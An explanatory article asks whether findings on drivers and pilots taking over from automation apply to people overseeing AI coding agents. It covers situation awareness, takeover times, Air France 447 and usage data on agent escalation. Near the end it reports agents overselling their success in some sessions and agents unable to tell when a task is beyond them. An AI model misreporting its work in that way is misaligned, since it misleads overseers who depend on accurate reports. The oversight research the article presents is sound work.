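# Do driving and aviation takeover findings apply when AI agents escalate to humans?

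## What happens when automation hands a task back to a person?

Automation rarely does a whole job. When it reaches something it cannot handle, a person has to take over. Researchers have studied this handback in aircraft since the 1970s, and later in industrial plants and cars. It now also happens in software, where AI agents work alone for a while and then hand the task back to the user.

Suppose a driver in slow motorway traffic is watching a film while an automated system steers, brakes and accelerates. There has been a serious crash ahead, and emergency crews are directing all traffic off at the next exit. The system cannot handle this, so it sounds an alert, and the driver has to take the wheel. The example, except for the film, comes from FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving.

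Now suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to move a company's invoicing code to a new database, then turns to other work. An hour later, the agent has edited about thirty files and stopped. It reports that a dozen tests still fail, that it cannot find the cause, and that the programmer will have to continue. An hour is unusually long for such an agent to work, but plausible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in early January 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and one in a thousand stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

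The programmer's helper is an AI agent, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Each use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, is a tool call. The driver and the programmer are both overseers, people who watch an automated system, approve its actions, answer its questions or take over from it. Both have just received a handback, meaning that the automation has stopped doing the task, or is about to, and they must continue it.

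### A driver who may look away

The car in the example has conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the scale from 0 to 5 in SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021). At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the driver must supervise it the whole time. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. The driver doesn't have to watch the road but is still needed when something goes wrong. A Level 4 system must also be able to bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help.

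A Level 3 driver needs "receptivity", which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring by pointing out that a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having watched it. The driver must therefore respond to an alert or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

The alert is the takeover request. In one of the standard's examples, a radar sensor fails, and the system issues the request and then keeps driving for several seconds while it slows down. Those seconds are the time budget, which is the time the system allows between its request and the moment it stops controlling the car. Takeover time is how long the driver needs. Some researchers measure it up to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint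 (2026) prefer to measure up to the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel, because returning the hands to the wheel is largely reflex and takes about the same time across situations. The average in experiments is usually a few seconds by either measure.

Sources disagree on whether Level 3 requires the driver to monitor the road. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, interpret it as assuming that the driver is monitoring "either implicitly or explicitly". The standard's wording contradicts this, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, tells drivers that they have no obligation to monitor while the feature is on. But Mutzenich and colleagues may be right about practice. Merat,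 Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, a paper by researchers from universities, carmakers and government bodies, accept that Level 3 takes the driver's attention off the road by design, but add that drivers may in reality have to keep watching to respond well. Carmakers are also still working out how to offer Level 3. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes-Benz had dropped its system from the 2026 S-Class while it develops one that works at higher speeds.

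### Situation awareness, and the loop

The usual view is that a driver who looks away loses situation awareness, a term that the researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995. It has three levels, each dependent on the one before.

The first level is perception. The driver sees cones and a police car, and the programmer sees that twelve tests have failed. The second is comprehension. The driver understands that the police are closing the motorway, and the programmer understands that all twelve failures involve dates. The third is projection, which means working out what will happen next. The driver expects the lorry alongside to cut across towards the exit, and the programmer realises that if this code goes live, customers will get invoices with the wrong due date. A person can have the first level without the others, and someone who has just looked up from a film or opened a long log of an agent's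 actions may well have only the first.

People who have stopped following a task closely enough to resume it well are "out of the loop". Merat and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about what the loop was, and defined it by physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who has given up control but keeps watching is *on* the loop, and one who isn't monitoring is out of it, even if they are holding the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these as points on a continuum, which seems right for agents as well. A programmer who reads each change as the agent makes it is on the loop, one who has walked away is out of it, and many are presumably in between, glancing at the screen now and then.

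### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why handbacks go badly. It is mainly about process plants, where control-room operators look after machinery that mostly runs itself, and it does not deal with cars. The five-page paper reports no experiment of its own and bases its argument on other people's studies.

Designers tend to regard the operator as slow and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they consist mainly of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

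Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of watching, the expert may have become a novice again. If someone has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, and the situation calls for more than ordinary skill. Knowledge also fades without use, because people retrieve what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

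The operator also relies on what she called working storage, a running knowledge of the process. It consists less of raw readings than of what the operator has concluded from them, namely what the plant is about to do and how to respond. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has not had that time and must act on very little information.

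Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more factors, the operator can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

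A programmer who takes over from an agent is in a similar position. The agent did the routine edits, and the twelve remaining failures are the ones it could not fix. The programmer has no working storage for the thirty files it changed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument directly to agents and conclude that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. However, this is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

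But Bainbridge's 1983 paper also recommends that a system shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Her concern was with systems such as aircraft in flight, which somebody has to stabilise first. She ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. A coding agent that has stopped has usually already shut down, so the programmer can diagnose the fault without having to stabilise anything first.

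### Four events, one name

Agents turn to people for several reasons, all called "escalation". The differences matter because findings about drivers who take the wheel may have little relevance to someone who clicks "yes" to approve a request.

The simplest handoff is the permission prompt. The agent has decided on an action, such as deleting the old invoice tables, and needs approval before it makes the tool call. Approval matters most for irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can reasonably undo, like sending an email or deleting data without a backup. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a self-driving shuttle in Bryan, Texas, which stops for a pedestrian or an object and then waits for a remote operator to authorise the restart. In early 2026 Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the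 default in Claude Code* announced a new default on several subscription plans, a mode that lets the agent run for longer without interruption.

An agent asks a clarifying question when it lacks information that the person has, such as which date format the customers expect. The closest equivalent in driving is what SAE International calls remote assistance. For example, a driverless car stops in front of a large object, and a person looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car does all the driving before and after. Deciding when an agent should ask is harder. One approach is to set an escalation threshold, so that the agent turns to a person when its estimated probability of being right falls below a set level. That works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

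The agent gives up the task and leaves the rest to the person only in a full handback. This is the kind of escalation that closely resembles a takeover, because the overseer has been doing something else and immediately needs both an up-to-date picture of the situation and the skill to do the work. Full handbacks may be fairly uncommon, since none of the five most common reasons Anthropic lists for Claude Code's stops is an outright handback.

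Sometimes a person interrupts the agent. This isn't strictly an escalation, because the agent didn't ask for help, but it is often counted with escalations because a person steps in. The driving equivalent is a driver using cruise control who sees the gap to the car ahead closing and brakes. Because that driver was already watching the road, experiments on people who had looked away provide little evidence about this kind of interruption.

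These categories overlap somewhat. A permission prompt that arrives an hour into a job may take nearly as much understanding to answer well as a handback. However, the person does not have to do the work, and nothing on the screen shows whether they thought carefully before answering "yes".

### Why it matters whether the findings carry over

Many plans for keeping agents safe rely on a person stepping in. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override, and that developers build agents to ask their users for approval. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. That view is sensible, but it depends heavily on people being able to intervene effectively after a long stretch of not being needed, which Bainbridge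 doubted they could do.

Designers need to know whether the findings from cars and cockpits also hold for people who oversee AI agents. If the same failures recur, a plan that relies on the overseer is weaker than it looks. But if some of them don't, copying remedies from cars, such as louder alerts, may address a problem that doesn't arise with agents and leave the real one unsolved.

A reasonable test of whether a vehicle finding applies to agents is whether the condition that produces it also holds for agents, whether the same mechanism operates, and whether anyone has measured the effect there. If the condition and mechanism match but nobody has measured the effect in agents, the finding is only a plausible guess about them.

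## What have driving and cockpit studies found about takeover?

Most of what researchers know about takeover comes from studies of driving, many of them done in simulators. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on the subject from 2010 to 2025. Fewer studies cover pilots and laboratory operators, but a larger share of them concern how people think after a handback.

### How quickly drivers respond

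The average takeover time in published experiments is 2.72 seconds, according to a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues. This is an average of mean times that range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. With a range that wide, the experiments can't all have measured the same thing. Participants in some were told to react as fast as they could, while those in others had a quiet road and no danger in sight. The average therefore summarizes the studies better than it predicts how long any particular driver would take.

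Takeover times are also right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. In one experiment with a ten-second time budget, the median was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver took 6.7. Several studies have found this skew, and it is probably a more reliable finding than the average. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time. When Wu and colleagues (2024) raised the time budget from 3 seconds to 11, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds to 3.47. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how quickly drivers think they need to respond.

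Takeover times are shorter on real roads. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from that data. These times don't show that real drivers are twice as good at taking over as drivers in simulators, because cars under development usually carry test drivers whose job is to watch the road. If most of these takeovers were theirs, the drivers were on the loop rather than out of it, and their times are little guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

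### Hands first, understanding later

A driver can hold the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a harder secondary task (whatever the driver does instead of driving) did not change how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel, but made the takeover clearly worse. In another experiment it cites, hands-on training helped drivers take control sooner but did not improve where they looked.

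Drivers take longer to understand the traffic around them than to take over the controls. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people short clips of motorway traffic and then asked them to reconstruct the scene. People's placement of the other cars stopped improving much after roughly 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Regaining steady control can take even longer. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over, more than ten times the average takeover time.

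Each of those figures comes from a single laboratory and would change with the road and the traffic. The finding that drivers can act before they understand the situation is better established, because studies using different methods support it. Liang and colleagues note, for example, that drivers given seven seconds to take over had low situation awareness, although most people can turn a wheel or press a brake well within that time.

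Researchers agree much less on what counts as a good takeover than on how long one takes. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality in the literature. One is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, and some researchers treat a longer time as a sign of quality. Others point out that a driver can achieve a longer time by braking violently, which is unpleasant and doesn't show composure. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether something harms takeover simply because they measured takeover quality differently.

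### Secondary tasks, traffic and ability

People tend to assume that the main danger is the film or the phone. The evidence is more mixed. Körber and colleagues (2016) varied the traffic and had some drivers hold a phone conversation before the takeover request. These are the mean takeover times in seconds, as Liang and colleagues report them:

| Traffic density | Younger, no task | Younger, phone | Older, no task | Older, phone |
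|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| High | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from low to high traffic added 0.9 to 1.0 seconds in every group. Most of this effect appeared by medium density. The phone conversation added at most 0.4 seconds, and older drivers in medium traffic were slightly faster with it. The standard deviations between drivers were about a second, as large as the whole effect of traffic.

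Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found something similar in a simulator. Every participant met two hazards, a pedestrian and a crashed vehicle, under three conditions: no extra task, a conversation, and a working-memory task. The type of hazard affected how people handled the car more than the extra tasks did. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable for the pedestrian than for the crashed vehicle.

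Some secondary tasks do slow takeover. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found slower takeovers when drivers had a device in their hands or a task that demanded their eyes, which a conversation leaves free. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of secondary tasks as unsettled. More complex tasks generally lengthen takeover time, but a moderate task can help a driver who would otherwise grow tired or let their mind wander. Most likely, the effect depends on whether the task occupies the driver's hands or eyes, and doing nothing for a long time also impairs takeover.

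Differences between people are just as hard to establish. Körber and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but in another study older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. Studies of gender have found effects in both directions. The effect of driving experience is more consistent. According to Schnebelen and colleagues, experienced drivers take over better than novices but no faster.

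Schnebelen and colleagues then studied which mental abilities help drivers take over. Their participants read scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes while a simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and within three seconds the first was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could brake hard, slow down to let both cars pass, or pull out between them.

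Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 hit something. Most of them avoided the obstacle ahead but missed the danger from behind and hit the first of the fast cars. Drivers who avoided a collision also remembered more of the surrounding vehicles correctly afterwards, as one would expect if situation awareness decided the outcome.

The drivers who avoided a collision did better on a test of spatial working memory, in which people repeat a sequence of squares that light up on a grid. Working memory was also the strongest predictor in a statistical model that classified 71% of drivers correctly. But guessing "no collision" every time would have been right for 56% of them, and the researchers picked the model from 32,767 combinations of measures, which tends to make the best one look more accurate than it is. The difference in working memory would not be statistically significant after correcting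 for the number of tests they ran, as they acknowledge. The same is true of the surprising finding that people who were better at suppressing a response crashed more often, perhaps because they had shut out the road to concentrate on their reading. Working memory probably does matter in a takeover this crowded, but one experiment of this kind is only suggestive.

### When the work is thinking, not steering

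The people in the studies above had to move a wheel or a pedal. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied a handback that required only mental work. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a choice. Some kept more control over the decisions than others. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide alone.

People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and people who had kept more control had lost less awareness. Participants who had relied on full automation could still report the basic facts, but they were worse at explaining what those facts meant for their goal. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because a person who works out an answer understands the situation better than one who reviews someone else's answer.

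The task was cognitive and involved no steering or flying, so lost manual skill and the time it takes to reach for a control can't explain the delay. The experiment is good evidence that being out of the loop can slow thinking, although it was a single laboratory study of a fairly simple task.

Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain how this might work in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. They describe a "passive information processor", someone who watches another controller's decisions and accepts or rejects them. This person scans the same displays as an active operator but never has to plan, choose or carry out anything. Automation may also mask a problem by compensating for it. In one of their examples, an engine on a Boeing 747 gradually lost power over the Pacific while the autopilot compensated. The pilots did not notice until the autopilot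 could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

Their experiment divided a task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. They worked at ten levels of automation, which assigned different functions to the computer. In some of the ten-minute trials, the students had to take over the whole task three times, for a minute each time. In others, the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was happening.

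The students got through the most work when they planned and the computer carried out the plan. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later paper by the same two researchers on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that this advantage held only while the automation worked. Students who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse when it failed.

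But in the 1999 paper, the students had higher situation awareness and less workload when the computer selected the option, which doesn't fully agree with Endsley and Kiris. Perhaps not having to choose freed them to watch a busy screen. So handing over a decision doesn't always reduce awareness. The effect seems to depend on which part of the work the automation does and how hard the rest is.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. Another study it cites found that people lost much of their understanding of a complex task when the level of automation was higher.

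In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind to see what happens as the degree of automation rises, meaning how much of the work the system does and how far it goes from gathering information towards acting on it. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people had less situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, which *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* quotes as "the higher they are, the further they fall". Both problems increased most sharply where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

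Some researchers doubt that the lumberjack effect occurs in real workplaces. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Onnasch and several co-authors replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect. Before the meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* had described the results of the few systematic studies as somewhat mixed. The effect seems reasonably well supported in the laboratory but may be weaker among professionals who know their plant and work in teams.

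### Startle and surprise

Pilots also face the shock of the handback itself, which few driving experiments measure. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) separates two reactions that people in aviation often confuse. Startle is a fast bodily response to something sudden and intense, like a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive, and it forces them to revise their understanding. It can occur without startle, such as when an expected event doesn't happen.

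Startle and surprise have different time courses. The startle reflex begins in the muscles of the face after about 14 milliseconds. It disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise lasts until the person has found an explanation, which takes longer the further reality is from what they expected. An analysis of a US database of aviation incidents found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle between 1994 and 2013, though people who file such reports may well use the words loosely.

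Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure startle and surprise separately. They put 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot flew eight scenarios. Two were normal, and the others included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a false stall warning, and cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Their speed on this side task was used to measure how well they were processing information. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been.

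Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly. Surprise had no significant association with performance, although the researchers had expected one. The study doesn't show that surprise is harmless, because the sample was small, the pilots rated themselves, and the number-clicking task measured spare mental capacity rather than whether a pilot had worked out what was wrong with the aircraft. Chen and colleagues call for more realistic ways to surprise people in experiments. The startle result agrees with earlier work and seems more dependable.

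### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders and published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Shortly after 2.10 a.m. the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

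About a second later one co-pilot said he had the controls, which is a very fast takeover. Apart from the speed readings, little was wrong with the aircraft, and it would have kept flying if he had left its pitch and thrust roughly as they were. Instead he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to go down, but he only partly corrected it.

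Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. By then a stall warning was sounding. It lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back on the stick.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Soon the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. Its measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the readings as invalid, which stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but when the co-pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

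The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they had stalled. It gave startle a major role in both the co-pilot's first inputs and the crew's failure to understand the situation. That is plausible for the first inputs. Diarra and colleagues mention a similar case, Colgan Air 3407, in which the pilot instinctively pulled back on the controls. But startle normally wears off within a minute, and this crew had more than four. The later minutes look more like unresolved surprise, probably made worse by stress, while three trained people failed to find an explanation that fitted what they saw and heard. Lack of practice also contributed, since neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Nobody can measure startle from a cockpit recording, so dividing blame among these causes is partly a judgement.

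Still, the accident shows that a fast response can be of little use. The co-pilot took control almost immediately but did not know what the aircraft was doing.

### What the experiments leave out

Air France 447 had been in the air for more than three and a half hours when the autopilot disconnected, and experiments rarely last nearly that long. Drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' study had been reading for about six minutes, and Kaber and Endsley's trials lasted ten minutes. If attention and awareness keep declining over an hour or an afternoon, these studies have measured only the early part of the decline.

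The participants also know that something is going to happen. Schnebelen and colleagues had drivers practise switching the automation on and off before the real test. Chen and colleagues gave pilots six abnormal events in about two hours, and added decoy runs of the number task so that pilots would not learn to expect trouble whenever the numbers began. Wu and colleagues report that takeover times get shorter as people gain experience with automated driving. Experiments therefore probably underestimate takeover times when a system that has worked for months fails for the first time.

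Nobody can die in a simulator, so people may be calmer than they would be on a road, or they may take less care. Liang and colleagues warn that simulator times can differ substantially from those in real cars. Wu and colleagues raise the same concern about models that predict takeover time, because researchers have built them mostly on simulator data. It isn't clear whether simulators make takeover times look longer or shorter. The on-road times are shorter, but that may be because those drivers were watching the road.

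Difficult scenarios can also make failure look more common than it is. Schnebelen and colleagues took their scenario from an earlier study, in which 59% of drivers crashed, because it split drivers into two groups of similar size. A test with a 44% collision rate helps to show who copes and why, but the rate is not an estimate of how often takeovers go wrong on a motorway. A two-hour session also can't show how years of leaving the work to a machine affect a person's skill, which was Bainbridge's first concern.

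## How does an AI agent's escalation differ from a takeover request?

The transfer test determines whether a vehicle finding also applies to agents by checking, in order, the condition under which the finding occurs, its mechanism and its measured size. If agents don't create the condition, the finding doesn't apply. If they do, the mechanism may work in much the same way, but researchers still have to measure the size of the effect in people who oversee agents.

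Findings on braking reaction time clearly don't apply to a programmer whose AI agent has stopped in a text session. Braking studies measure how many seconds a driver in a moving car takes to see a hazard ahead and move a foot to the pedal. The programmer faces no collision and has no pedal to reach, so there is no point in converting those seconds into an estimate of the programmer's response time.

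The finding that drivers can act before they understand the situation could apply more readily to AI escalations, because it requires only that responding be easier than understanding. Anyone who can answer an agent's long message by typing "yes" meets that condition. The times measured in driving studies don't transfer, though. People needed 7 to 12 seconds to place the cars in a motorway scene, which doesn't show how long they would need to make sense of twelve failing tests.

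Similar numbers don't prove that a finding transfers. A programmer who takes forty minutes to answer an agent's question may have been at lunch, so the delay isn't necessarily a slow takeover.

### Why agents stop, and why people stop them

Whether a condition holds depends on what agents and their users do, and Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code has some of the best data on that. It measured how long turns last. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median stayed fairly steady at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

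After a 45-second turn, people have hardly had time to fall out of the loop. They will usually remember what they asked for, and many will have been watching. The drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, had been reading for about six minutes. After a 45-minute turn, an overseer may no longer be following the work at all. Research on people who are out of the loop therefore applies to a small share of turns, though probably the ones in which the agent has made the most changes.

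Anthropic also had Claude, its language model, sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
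| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of the stops are requests for a decision or information, after which the agent can carry on. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) distinguishes shared control, in which person and machine do the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they do it at different times. A takeover is traded control, but a programmer who chooses between two approaches neither shares nor trades control, because the agent still does all the work.

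The closest equivalent to a takeover comes in the 14% of interruptions where users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. Unlike a driver who gets a takeover request, those users chose when to step in.

Users also change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions increased too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, ready to intervene, which driving research would call being on the loop.

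That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse, so turning approvals off may itself explain some of the increase. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. An interruption rate also leaves out the times when users should have stepped in but didn't.

The study is also limited to one provider's customers, who use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, which they can test and review before releasing it. Anthropic notes that oversight may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Claude produced the classifications, and the researchers couldn't check them against the underlying conversations because of privacy rules. The data also predate Claude Code's new default mode.

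### Newer data

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently found a pattern of turn lengths much like Anthropic's. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

The two studies disagree about whether the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The researchers may have counted questions differently, and developers who publish their logs are unlikely to be typical. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an agent will usually ask before its user has to step in.

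Some agents now run for longer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, reports a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes for Claude Code, based on a software vendor's own data from spring 2026. Some of that time was idle, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. But the longest turns also produced about twenty times as many commits, or saved sets of code changes, as ordinary turns, which supports the suspicion that these rare turns leave the overseer with the most to catch up on.

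Data on another company's agent show even less contact. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found no human intervention in 58% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that GitHub's Copilot agent submitted. When people did intervene, the median was two rounds of comments and further work.

### The two situations compared

| Feature | Driver who gets a takeover request | Overseer of an AI agent |
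|---|---|---|
| Does the world keep moving? | Yes, by about 30 metres a second at 110 km/h | Usually not while the agent waits |
| What does the person perceive directly? | The road, the traffic and the car's motion | Text, such as messages, logs and changed files |
| Who decides to hand over? | The system, at limits its designers set, or the driver | The model, a permission rule or the user |
| How many systems does one person watch? | One | Often one, sometimes five or more |
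| Has the person ever done the task? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Is the set of possible actions fixed? | Yes: steer, brake, accelerate | No |
| Can the system explain itself in words? | Barely, with an alert or a short message | Yes, at length, but not always accurately |

An agent that has asked a question can usually wait for an answer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) often leaves Claude Code sessions for an hour, or for a day or longer, and had 11 of them open when he wrote about it. But the delay can still do harm. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Some agents also work in conditions that can change while they wait. The Anthropic study found agents that appeared to trade cryptocurrency, although it could not determine whether the trades were real.

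The difference in what people perceive may matter more. A driver who looks up sees the lorry alongside without trying, whereas a programmer has to read a terminal to reach even the first level of situation awareness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. That would take about ten minutes to read, and presumably few people read it all.

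In a car with conditional automation, engineers decide in advance which conditions lead to a takeover request. An agent's permission prompts can work similarly. For example, a rule can require approval before any deletion. But the questions an agent raises itself depend on the model detecting that it needs help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and concluded that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Takeover experiments mostly measure what happens after an alert, so they offer little help with agents that fail to stop when they should.

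A driver also has only one car to watch, while a person may supervise several AI agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at the same time. Inside the company, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, because they have unlimited use of the product, but they may show where heavy use is heading.

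Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel, most often three. These people missed requests for input, forgot which session was doing what, and struggled to regain context after an interruption. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, the developers finished 63% more short tasks per unit of time, but their sense of control and of success in redirecting the agents did not improve significantly. It is apparently much easier to show people which agent needs help than to help them decide what to do about it.

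Running several agents also makes people more likely to lose track of which mode the automation is in. Pilots and drivers sometimes make this error, and de Winter and colleagues list it among the main pitfalls of automation. Someone with one agent that asks before acting and another that doesn't could easily confuse the two. The condition and mechanism behind the error both seem to apply to agents, but we can't use the vehicle research to estimate how often it happens with them.

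The most neglected difference may be whether the person has ever done the task. De Winter and colleagues use a common definition of automation, in which a machine performs a function that a person used to perform. Every licensed driver has driven, but many people now use agents to write software they could not have written themselves. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, sessions that produced code ended in verified success 34% of the time for people in software occupations and 29% for everyone else, a surprisingly small gap.

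Among sessions that ran into trouble, those with users whom Claude rated as novices at the task failed with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Bainbridge's argument about fading skill does not apply to these users, because they had no skill to lose. They are worse off than her out-of-practice operators, who had once known how to run the plant.

An agent's clearest advantage over a car is that it can describe what it tried and answer follow-up questions, which an alarm can't do. The explanation helps only if it is true. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their data by the research group Transluce, which found that agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions.

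### Do open-ended tasks break the analogy?

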